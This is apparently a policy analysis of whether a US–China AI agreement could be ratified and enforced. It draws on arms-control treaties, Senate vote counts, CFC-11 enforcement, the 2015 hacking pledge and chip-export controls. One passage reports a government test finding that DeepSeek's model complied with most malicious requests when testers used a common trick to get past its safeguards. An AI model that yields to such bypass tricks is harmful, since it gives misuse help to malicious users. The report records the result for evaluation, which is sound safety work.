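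The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to the limits in SALT II for several years. Ronald Reagan, who had called the treaty fatally flawed, promised in 1982 to do nothing to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 his administration took a missile submarine out of service to stay within one of the limits. It also accused the Soviet Union of violations, including testing a forbidden new missile, and in November 1986 it deliberately exceeded the limits itself. By then the treaty would have expired even if it had been ratified.

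The United States observed the limits in SALT II for about seven years after signing it in 1979, although the Senate never approved the treaty. Predicting the Senate's decision was therefore not enough to predict whether the United States would comply. Restraint lasted partly because each side could count the other's missile silos and submarines from satellites and could build more if the other did. Under a limit on AI training, each side could still respond to a breach by expanding its own training, but it could not check whether the other had complied, at least until inspectors can tell what a data centre is computing.

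### START II: seven years in the Russian parliament

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side's long-range nuclear warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the core of Russia's force. The Russian parliament that would decide on ratification did not yet exist, so nobody could have counted its votes at signature. Yeltsin dissolved the old parliament by force that autumn, and a new constitution created the State Duma. He later submitted the treaty, and six months after that, in December 1995, the Communists became the Duma's largest party.

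The US Senate approved START II in January 1996 by 87 to 4. American officials expected the Duma to follow, and Yeltsin repeatedly assured them that it would. The Americans would not start talks on deeper cuts until the treaty was in force. In 1997 the two governments extended the treaty's deadlines to give Russia more time. But the Duma put off a vote in December 1998 after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and again the next spring when NATO bombed Yugoslavia.

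Those crises were hard to predict, but the underlying objection to the treaty was predictable. To keep as many warheads as the treaty allowed, Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles that it could not afford. Many deputies also wanted a guarantee that the United States would stay in the ABM Treaty. Yeltsin's assurances were good evidence of what he wanted, but he did not control the Duma, so they were weak evidence of what it would do.

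A new Duma, friendlier to the government, approved START II in April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, three weeks after Vladimir Putin's election as president. It specified that the treaty would take effect only after the United States had ratified a set of 1997 agreements, some of which concerned missile defence. The Senate never approved them. In June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The treaty never came into force, so a correct forecast of the Duma's approval would not have been enough to predict whether it would take effect.

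### What the statistics leave out

Of these four agreements, only the test ban was formally defeated. Kyoto and SALT II never came to a vote, and the Duma approved START II. Counting only formal defeats makes the US Senate look very reliable, because it has rejected only about two dozen treaties since 1789 and approved more than 1,500.

Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson avoided part of this problem in *Delayed Ratification* (2013) by studying delay as well as failure. They examined more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. They used survival analysis, which includes pending treaties by estimating the chance that a treaty not yet ratified will be ratified in the next period. If that chance were a constant 30% a year, about half of all treaties would be ratified after two years and 83% after five. Haftel and Thompson found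 that ratification took longer where the executive faced stronger domestic constraints, such as a legislature able to block the treaty.

This supports Putnam's view that the need for domestic approval constrains governments, and the sample is far larger than any set of famous cases. The length of the delay would not carry over to AI agreements, because investment treaties seldom affect national security and most governments have signed many of them. Delay may also do more damage in AI. A limit on training runs set in 2027 could have very little effect by 2029 if companies had learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

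The study could not remove another distortion, which affects every sample of signed agreements. Governments rarely sign agreements they expect their legislatures to reject. Suppose leaders consider 100 agreements, of which 60 are easy, each with a 95% chance of approval, and 40 are hard, each with a 30% chance. If leaders signed all 100, about 69 would pass. If they signed the 60 easy ones and only five of the hard ones, about 58 or 59 of the 65 would pass, or 90%. An analyst who applied that 90% rate to a hard agreement, such as a cap on computing power, would overstate its chance of approval threefold.

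The selection can also make ratification look less likely than it is. If a government known for counting votes carefully signs an agreement that looks hard to ratify, it may have seen support that outsiders missed. Its signature is weaker evidence if it has often miscounted before, or if it gains something from signing an agreement that never takes effect.

### The first AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Its parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain,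 Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. Ten signatories had signed on the opening day, and nine of them had still not ratified more than two years later.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect about three months after the fifth, according to LexBlog. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

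The convention's terms do not explain the delay, since they would not limit any training run. According to the Council of Europe, the convention also leaves out national defence and most research and development, and it doesn't oblige governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, draws on an analysis by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who argues that governments already gain in reputation from signing, while the text is loose enough that signing forces no immediate change at home. Portfolio adds that ratification may require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic rules. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties would also begin to interpret it and monitor compliance.

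The EU's case supports this explanation. It had already passed its AI Act, a detailed law on AI systems, and declared when ratifying that it would use this law to apply the convention to private companies, so it needed little new legislation. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported that the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Norway, by contrast, promised at signature to apply the convention's obligations to private companies but has not ratified.

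No parliament is known to have rejected the convention, so ratifying it has been a low priority so far. This is weak evidence that a US-China agreement would also be ratified slowly, since both leaders would give it much more attention, although it would also require much more of their companies. It is stronger evidence that a signature does not reliably mean approval will soon follow.

### Counting to 67

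On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on advanced AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their call for standards on development and testing, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of the terms. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. The signatories included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren, Tammy Duckworth and Ben Ray Luján.

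A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. The letter is the best evidence of support so far, but it is not a promise to vote for any particular text. Other Democrats have been more guarded. In May, ten Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee issued a joint statement on the Beijing summit. Traders Union's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI* summarises their view that AI talks could be useful but must not weaken American technology safeguards. Van Hollen and Duckworth signed both documents, so at most 25 senators signed one or both.

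Semafor asked three more senators about the talks that month. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and expected it to steal intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported a dialogue "just so there is some kind of international agreement". If Kim was not among the 17, these documents include 27 senators who sounded at all favourable, and Lankford is the only Republican among them.

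The November elections made it easier for a treaty to win Senate approval. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and Republicans 44, according to CBS News (2026), compared with 47 and 53 in the outgoing Senate. If every Democrat supported a treaty, it would then need 11 Republican votes instead of 20. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, in December 2010, but President Barack Obama had promised large sums to modernise nuclear weapons to win them over, and senators had decades of experience with such treaties.

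Assuming full Democratic support is optimistic. The nine new Democratic seats include ones in Texas, Kansas, South Carolina, Mississippi and Alaska, where voting for a treaty with China could hurt a senator politically. Some signatories of the letter may also leave the Senate in January. If six of the 56 Democrats voted no, the number of Republicans needed would rise to 17.

Advanced chips could divide the Democrats further. The ten on the Foreign Relations Committee wanted stricter export controls, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, pressed Trump in September to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) reported that the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Tom Cotton had introduced a resolution in November 2025 to keep advanced AI chips from China. Senators of both parties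 have therefore supported the policy that Beijing most wants to end. A treaty that relaxed the controls could lose many of the Democrats it depends on, but China might not be interested in a treaty that kept the controls.

Trump could change the vote count. Republican senators have much more reason to follow a president of their own party, and experiments on public opinion suggest that hawkish presidents can win support for such a deal more easily than dovish ones. But he has shown no interest in a treaty, and the Senate can consent only to one he submits. If he campaigned for an agreement on testing that included inspections and kept the chip controls, 67 votes would be within reach. Without his support, there is little sign that 11 Republicans would vote for it.

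### How another route changes the count

| Route | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree | Republicans needed if 50 Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 11 | 17 |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | 60 to end debate | 4 | 10 |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | None | None |

Getting an agreement approved by Congress looks much easier than getting a treaty through the Senate. Congress used this route in 1972, when it approved the first US-Soviet limits on offensive missiles by joint resolution. The House would have to agree too, but Democrats will also control it from January. Congress can also authorise agreements in advance, as it did in 2018 for agreements on sharing electronic data. It could do the same for agreements to exchange AI test results, which the president could then conclude.

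The president's own authority would be enough for an agreement to exchange testing methods. For other agreements, the State Department uses eight criteria to decide whether a treaty is appropriate, including the risk to the nation as a whole, any effect on state laws, the need for new legislation and the preference of Congress. At least the first three would favor a treaty for a cap on training runs. Mulligan notes that no court has settled which agreements must go to the Senate, and it is unclear whether courts would give effect to an agreement that Congress opposed in an area where the president's own authority was in doubt. A 1961 law also restricts the president's power to accept significant limits on American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, which could matter for military AI.

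If the president also needed a new law to make companies obey the cap, the executive agreement would only postpone the vote. China might start restraining its own laboratories and then find that the law could not get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. If a treaty took effect only after both sides had ratified it, a failed vote would at least come before either side had given anything up.

Trump leaves office in January 2029, and his successor could end an executive agreement without anyone's approval. Foreign governments sometimes know of this risk before they sign. In March 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating with Iran, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iran still concluded the deal, and Trump withdrew the United States from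 it in 2018.

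## Evidence from enforcement records: what governments made their own people do

Even if no president revokes an agreement, it can fail because companies and officials ignore it. Governments seldom admit that this is happening, and some do not know. They can usually report how many inspectors they sent out and how many fines they collected, but those figures measure effort. To find out whether the effort worked, an assessor needs a measurement of the forbidden activity itself, preferably made by someone the government does not control.

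### A banned gas in the air

CFC-11, a gas once used in refrigeration and to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, all countries were supposed to stop producing it by 2010. China, the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, received foreign money to convert its industry and reported that it had met the deadline.

Two scientific networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. The gas lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere, so without any emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.9% a year. Leaks from old foam and chillers slow this decline, but it should have sped up as those products ran out.

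Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2013 as in the previous decade. That implied extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The evidence pointed to new production, probably in East Asia.

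The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers and had them tested. It concluded that foam makers had secretly gone back to CFC-11 because the legal substitute had become expensive (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). China was phasing out that substitute too, and new building standards had raised demand for it. In July 2018 the EIA gave its report to delegates at a treaty meeting. China's delegation denounced "baseless accusations", but the authorities were already checking the 19 companies the EIA had identified. According to the EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, a Chinese embassy later wrote that inspectors had found CFC-11 at one of the companies and nothing at 12, and that six cases were still open.

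*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then located much of the source. The study used measurements from two stations downwind of China, one in South Korea and one in Japan, and wind models to work out where polluted air had come from. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40–60% of the global rise. Most of the increase came from two provinces, Shandong and Hebei.

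A centre under China's environment ministry replied that significant use of CFC-11 in the country was "impossible", citing a national inspection campaign that had found no large-scale use (Hou, 2019, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*).

### What the inspectors found

UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) reproduces China's own account of that campaign to the other parties. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies, tested products from 394 of them and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, about $200,000. In 2018 and 2019 the ministry also closed three secret CFC-11 plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop. Together they held about 43 tonnes of the gas.

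The treaty's technical experts, by contrast, thought that illegal production had reached 40,000–70,000 tonnes a year. Clare Perry of the EIA told Cooling Post that three such small plants could not account for it. A raid finds only what is in the storeroom that day, so seizures don't measure yearly production. Still, the estimated yearly production was roughly a thousand times the amount seized, and earlier enforcement had caught little more. China Daily reported that the authorities seized 84 tons of CFC-11 in 14 cases from 2010 to mid-2018.

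Then emissions fell. The figures below come from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) by NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the two networks. They are in thousands of tonnes a year, with margins of one standard deviation.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years (world 2014–2018, eastern China 2014–2017) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
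| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10,000 tonnes below their peak, with a margin of error of 3,000 tonnes, so measurement error alone is very unlikely to explain the fall. Inspection results alone would not have shown this fall. In the summer of 2019, inspectors tested products from 322 companies and sent samples from 37 to laboratories for a second test, a much larger share than the year before. They found more suspicious samples even though emissions were low because they had gone to the provinces where they expected problems.

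Beijing's response probably explains only part of the fall in emissions. Emissions of two related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017–2018, and the first study did not appear until May 2018. Central inspectors had been closing small polluting factories in the region since 2017, and may have closed some illegal CFC plants without knowing what they made. Eastern China also accounts for only 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has identified where the rest of the fall occurred, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough.

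Researchers also dispute how much gas the illegal plants made. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) modelled how foam in buildings and refrigerators from earlier decades releases the gas when they reach the end of their lives. It estimated that, without illegal production, global emissions would have been 43,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018, and at most about 56,000. The atmospheric estimate is 69,000, so old foam could explain part of the rise. It does not easily explain why emissions then dropped by a quarter in a single year, and the police did find illegal plants. Chinese companies most likely broke the ban on a large scale, though perhaps a smaller one than the treaty's experts thought.

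Yang attributes the failure mostly to a lack of capacity. Around 50 companies make ozone-depleting chemicals legally in China, and officials inspect them often. But the foam industry has many small firms, and inspectors had neither the equipment nor the procedures to find a gas they believed had disappeared. Penalties were also low. The six fines of 2018 averaged about 230,000 yuan. At that level, a company that used 100 tonnes a year, saved 1,000 yuan on each tonne and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught would gain 100,000 yuan and expect to lose 23,000 in fines. China raised the penalties substantially in 2024.

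The ministry also monitored carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11 and which only 16 Chinese companies produced as a by-product. In June 2019 it began stationing inspectors at all 16 companies, and it ordered the companies to install meters that report their output. This is far less work than testing thousands of batches of foam, and monitoring chips might similarly make AI agreements easier to enforce.

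China has apparently kept up some of this effort. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a lasting fall in emissions of a closely related gas. But Yang notes that rising levels of two other controlled chemicals, detected in 2023 and 2024, have brought China under suspicion again. In 2017, an analyst relying on official reports would have rated China's compliance with the Montreal Protocol as close to perfect. The 2018 headlines, in turn, did not show how quickly the central government could act once it had a reason to.

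### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security. Like later commitments on AI, it was political and had no inspections. It applied mainly to soldiers, intelligence officers and their contractors, so it tested whether Xi would restrain people who already worked for him.

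The closest thing to an independent measurement came from companies that protect corporate networks. In June 2016 the American firm FireEye published a review of 72 hacking groups that it believed were in China or served Chinese state interests. The number of networks it saw them break into fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Another firm, CrowdStrike, had reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to enter the networks of seven American technology and drug companies in the first three weeks after the promise, starting the day after it was made.

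Both reports can be accurate, since a steep fall still leaves some attacks. It is harder to tell what caused the fall, which FireEye says began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption in them, which gave him his own reasons to stop officers from stealing secrets for private clients. In the weeks before his visit to Washington, US officials indicated that they were preparing sanctions. Xi may therefore have largely decided to reduce the hacking before he promised to do so.

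Some of the fall in detected break-ins may also have occurred because the hackers became more careful. Suppose FireEye could detect 60% of break-ins in 2013 but only 20% in 2016. Then 60 detected cases in 2013 would imply 100 actual break-ins, and ten in 2016 would imply 50. Actual break-ins would have fallen by half, even though detected cases fell by more than four-fifths. Many experts believe that the work did pass from military units that were easier to detect to the more skilful Ministry of State Security.

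In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of its 2015 agreement with the United States on commercial hacking. The next month the United States charged two men with a long campaign of such hacking, which prosecutors said they had carried out in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Several allies joined in the accusation, which China denied. The United States was in a trade war with China and had an interest in publicising Chinese misconduct, but the indictment described particular intrusions, which victims and security firms could compare with their own records.

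Xi probably did reduce this kind of theft for a time, at least by the military, while the threat of sanctions was fresh. There is little evidence that he could not control his hackers, and more that he restrained them only as long as it suited him. Hacking is also harder to monitor from outside than the gas the ozone stations measured, because hackers can learn to avoid detection. The people behind a secret training run could do the same.

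### How evenly China applies its AI rules

China's 2023 registration rule for public AI services places a real burden on companies. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan 2026) explains that developers put thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics to a model, which must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". They screen the training data in a similar way. At first, some companies waited several months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services. Companies would probably not have accepted those delays if they thought they could ignore the rule.

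According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a newer rule has, since September 2025, required services to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata, and required platforms that distribute the content to check for the metadata label.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, found in its 2025 report on China that regulators relied on campaign-style enforcement, with short drives ordered from above and weak routine enforcement between them. It called the results "selective and uneven". The official figures fit this description. The Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in about the first two months of a drive that began in April 2025, and it launched another drive a year later. The Legal 500 lists failure to register among the offences targeted in the 2026 drive, so some services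 were evidently still operating unregistered more than two and a half years after the registration rule took effect. In June 2026 the agency opened a platform for public complaints about AI.

Sheehan gives a more favourable account. He thinks enforcement has become much more streamlined and reasonable because regulators, who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, have since met companies regularly and reviewed their test results. He and Concordia AI may be describing different companies. The regulator can meet Alibaba or DeepSeek every month, but it can't do that with thousands of small app makers, so it deals with them in bursts of enforcement. If so, the rules most reliably constrain the companies that an agreement about advanced models would cover.

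Which rules regulators enforce matters as much as how evenly they enforce them. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Another laboratory should repeat the test, because the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, wanted to discourage people from using Chinese models. If the result was right, a company that had passed the political test still had weak protection against misuse. There is no publicly known case of a Chinese regulator keeping a model off the market because it could help someone make a weapon.

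Outsiders could test the labelling rule without anyone's permission by generating 400 videos with popular Chinese services, posting them and checking which ones carry both labels. If 80% did, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Repeating the test every month would show whether compliance rises during a campaign and falls afterwards. Official talks are less suited to checking compliance. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that a dialogue often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, but adds that this does not guarantee action.

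### A prediction that a treaty would fail in China

In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a treaty that would prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI for 20 years. Each country would set up a regulator, independent of politicians, that licenses large models and can stop a training run or dissolve a company. In 2025 a red-team exercise, in which a critic attacks a plan to find its weak points, examined how this would work in China and predicted that it would fail in several ways.

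The regulator would depend on the party and gradually begin to overlook occasional underreported training runs and rigged tests. Local officials would protect a laboratory that brought their city jobs and prestige. The laboratory could train several smaller models, each below the legal limit, and merge them after an audit. The national government might lose interest in the treaty once it could make its own advanced chips. The recommendation from the exercise was to demand competence and results that others can check, instead of independence.

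Some of its examples support its argument better than others. To show that Chinese regulators lack independence, it cited the share sale of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Regulators halted the sale in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. The decision was political, but it also showed that the state could stop one of its most valuable private companies at very short notice. A regulator that obeys the leadership is a weak check on it, but could help enforce an agreement the leadership wants to keep.

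Air pollution was the clearest example of local protection. In 2013 China set air-quality targets for 2017, and officials in the industrial provinces around Beijing under-reported emissions and switched off monitors. According to the exercise, this changed only when central inspection teams bypassed local government. The first team went to Hebei at the start of 2016. By the end of 2017, teams had visited every province and the authorities had disciplined about 18,000 officials. The official averages for fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre of air, allow a rough check.

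| Year | 74 large cities | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 72 | 90 |
| 2014 | 64 | 86 |
| 2015 | 55 | 81 |
| 2016 | 50 | 73 |
| 2017 | 47 | 58 |

Across the 74 cities, about two-thirds of the improvement came before the central teams arrived, so "only" is too strong. The targets, weaker demand for steel and coal, and better equipment in power stations had already improved the air. In Beijing, whose air depends heavily on Hebei's factories, nearly three-quarters of the improvement came afterwards. This supports the exercise's claim for the region it was about, although favourable weather in late 2017 also helped.

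These figures deserve some trust because, between 2012 and 2014, the central government installed monitors that sent their readings directly to Beijing. Michael Greenstone and colleagues showed in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) that reported levels of larger particles jumped by about 35% as soon as a city's monitors became automatic. Satellite data showed no such jump, so the air had not changed, and local officials must have been reporting false figures before. Cheating continued on a smaller scale. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the intakes of two monitors, and a court later jailed them. In March 2021, the environment minister made an unannounced visit to the steel city of Tangshan and caught four mills evading production limits.

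Of the areas examined, China did best in civil nuclear safety. The regulator belongs to a ministry, and a handful of state-owned groups run the reactors. No serious accident at a Chinese nuclear power station is publicly known. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the government stopped approving new reactors for more than a year while it checked the existing ones. Monitors in neighbouring countries would also have detected any large release of radiation, so the evidence that none occurred does not come only from China.

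International inspection contributed less to that success than the exercise implied. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors look for diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and only at facilities that China has offered. The agency's experts review safety when China invites them. Without a foreign partner inside the plant, the public might never have heard of a smaller incident at the Taishan power station in 2021. The French partner, worried about a build-up of gas in one reactor, asked the US government for permission to share technical help, and CNN found out. Chinese officials then acknowledged that a few fuel rods had been damaged and said that the reactor was operating safely. The operator shut it down at the end of July.

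The exercise's example of evasion by companies was Pinduoduo, a shopping company whose app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect data and interfere with its competitors. Independent researchers exposed the practice, and Google suspended the app in March 2023. The case is good evidence that a large Chinese technology company will break rules when nobody inside it objects and no regulator is looking. But companies in many countries have done the same, so it does not justify the exercise's claim that such evasion would be disproportionately likely in China.

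### American chip controls

The best American comparison to these cases is the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022. It shows how well the United States can make technology companies and their customers obey a rule it considers vital. But the government adopted this domestic law for its own reasons, so it offers little evidence of whether Washington would keep a promise to Beijing.

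Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They based this on news reports, resellers' advertisements and shipping data, and the range is wide because no one can observe much of the smuggling directly. Smuggling on the scale of the middle estimate would still be a serious failure of enforcement.

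The agency responsible, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, had a budget of about $190 million in 2025 for controls on thousands of products. Early that year, one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region many of the chips passed through. This is the same shortage of capacity that kept Chinese inspectors from policing foam makers.

Prosecutors became more active in late 2025. In December the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or about 4% of the middle estimate for 2024. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, in a much larger case over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors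 said many of the servers had gone on to China, but the charges have yet to be tested in court. The government has also punished large companies, including the software firm Cadence, which pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay about $140 million for selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university.

On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Exports like those in the case might therefore have become eligible for a licence. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese enforcement comes in intense bursts, and American enforcement is similarly uneven because the rule itself changes with the president's priorities.

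From this record alone, Chinese analysts would rightly conclude that the United States punishes some large offenders, often years late, and misses much of the chip smuggling. Smugglers use shell companies in other countries, where American officials have few powers. A cap on training runs would be easier to enforce inside the United States, because the largest runs take place in a small number of American data centres owned by well-known companies.

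### European powers and postponed duties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These formal powers are stronger than any the American testing centre has, and they cover the largest American laboratories because those laboratories sell in Europe.

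No fine under these powers is publicly known, but they are less than four months old, so the absence of fines means very little. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. If AI cases take as long, the first penalty would come in late 2028 at the earliest. Analysts could find out sooner whether the Commission has demanded access to a model and whether the company complied. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the rules.

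The European Union has meanwhile postponed other duties. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products such as machinery have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards, and many member states had also been late in appointing their regulators. Companies and the US government had pressed for looser rules too. The delay is therefore evidence of weak capacity, and perhaps of weakening will. But it was made by open legislative vote, so foreign governments had plenty of warning, which China's partners in the ozone treaty did not.

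### From one field to another

These cases differ in how much leaders cared, how well outsiders could see, and how many people had to obey.

| Case | Who had to obey | What outsiders could see | Priority for leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Many small companies | Emissions, after several years | Low until 2018, then high | Large breach, then a steep fall |
| Commercial hacking | State services and contractors | Only detected break-ins | High in 2015, lower later | Fewer detected break-ins, then new accusations |
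| Air pollution | Thousands of factories and local officials | Particles in the air | High from 2013 | Large improvement, some cheating |
| Nuclear safety | A few state companies | Large accidents | High | No known serious accident |
| US chip controls | A few chipmakers, many resellers | Very little | Changeable | Extensive smuggling, some large prosecutions |

How high a priority the government gives an issue seems to matter most. China's air improved even though thousands of factories had to change, while a few hacking units went back to stealing trade secrets when the pressure eased. But five cases chosen because they are well known cannot separate the three influences, particularly since the influences affect one another. For example, the Chinese government started to care about CFC-11 because foreigners could measure it.

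Few companies in either country could exceed a high cap on training runs, perhaps a dozen in China and fewer in America, so enforcement would resemble nuclear safety more than foam. The Ant case suggests that Xi could stop any of the Chinese companies, and Trump says he has already made an American one change course. Violations would be hard to detect, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is computing. Priorities also work against enforcement, since both leaders describe AI as a race and Chinese local officials win promotion for growth. If Xi and Trump both wanted a cap, each could probably make his country's largest companies obey while he was paying attention. Neither country's record gives much reason to expect routine enforcement to continue once the leader's attention moved elsewhere.

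Labelling reverses two of these conditions. Thousands of services would have to comply, many of them small, but anyone with a phone can check whether they do. Enforcement would therefore be patchy, and the gaps would be easy to find. Military AI is the hardest case to judge from these records. The armed forces have strong discipline and few units to control, but outsiders see almost nothing, and commanders may regard the restriction as a threat to their soldiers' lives. The closest precedent is the hacking promise, after which detected violations fell at first and accusations came three years later. A government that relied on such a promise would need to keep checking long after the first encouraging reports.

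## Evidence from archives: how well governments have read each other's divisions

Whether leaders can keep a promise depends partly on the people around them, so foreign analysts try to work out who supports an agreement, who opposes it and who could stop it. They seldom learn at the time whether they were right. Decades later, when governments open their files, historians can compare what foreigners believed about a leadership with what its members were writing to one another, and they usually find that the foreigners had judged the leadership poorly.

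### How often rivals tried, and how well they did

The broadest comparison is *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), in which Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied about sixteen international crises between 1898 and 1973. Putnam reports that the top decision-makers were not united in half of them. Their opponents only occasionally tried to assess such divisions, and "when they tried they did pretty miserably".

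A good assessment of the other government's divisions would have helped in choosing between offers and threats. If a hard-line majority includes a few ministers who are inclined to compromise, a moderate offer may win them over and create a new majority. But if moderates are narrowly in charge, a threat may drive the waverers towards the hardliners. Snyder and Diesing therefore advised governments to look at the other side's coalition before choosing. They also found outcomes considerably easier to predict once they understood the bargaining inside each government.

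The verdict "pretty miserably" is not a failure rate, and it rests on few attempts because governments seldom tried. They were also in crises and had little time, whereas AI negotiators may have months or years. But Putnam thought the verdict also held in normal times, citing the 1978 Bonn summit. The governments there were friends and could read one another's newspapers, yet their negotiators were usually wrong about politics in the other capitals. Most American officials did not see that Chancellor Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus he was resisting. Even insiders disagreed about what had happened in their own country. A Japanese finance ministry official attributed Japan's change of policy 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty.

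The Bonn deal still worked, partly because some officials wanted their own governments to do what foreign governments were demanding. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on its oil imports. An official who does this weakens his own government's bargaining position, so the invitation is better evidence of a real division than a complaint about parliament would be.

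*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven studies of negotiations on subjects from human rights to trade. Evans concluded that leaders had rarely limited their own freedom to make concessions on purpose, and that the tactic had rarely worked when they did. If so, an analyst who treats every claim of domestic constraint as a trick will be too suspicious. The book also includes cases in which negotiators misjudged their own side. Helen Milner's chapter covers the oil agreement that the Roosevelt administration signed with Britain in August 1944. Independent American oil producers feared that it would bring federal control of their industry, and the administration had to withdraw it from the Senate within months. A revised version never came to a vote. British officials who had relied on the American negotiators' judgment of the Senate would have made the same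 mistake.

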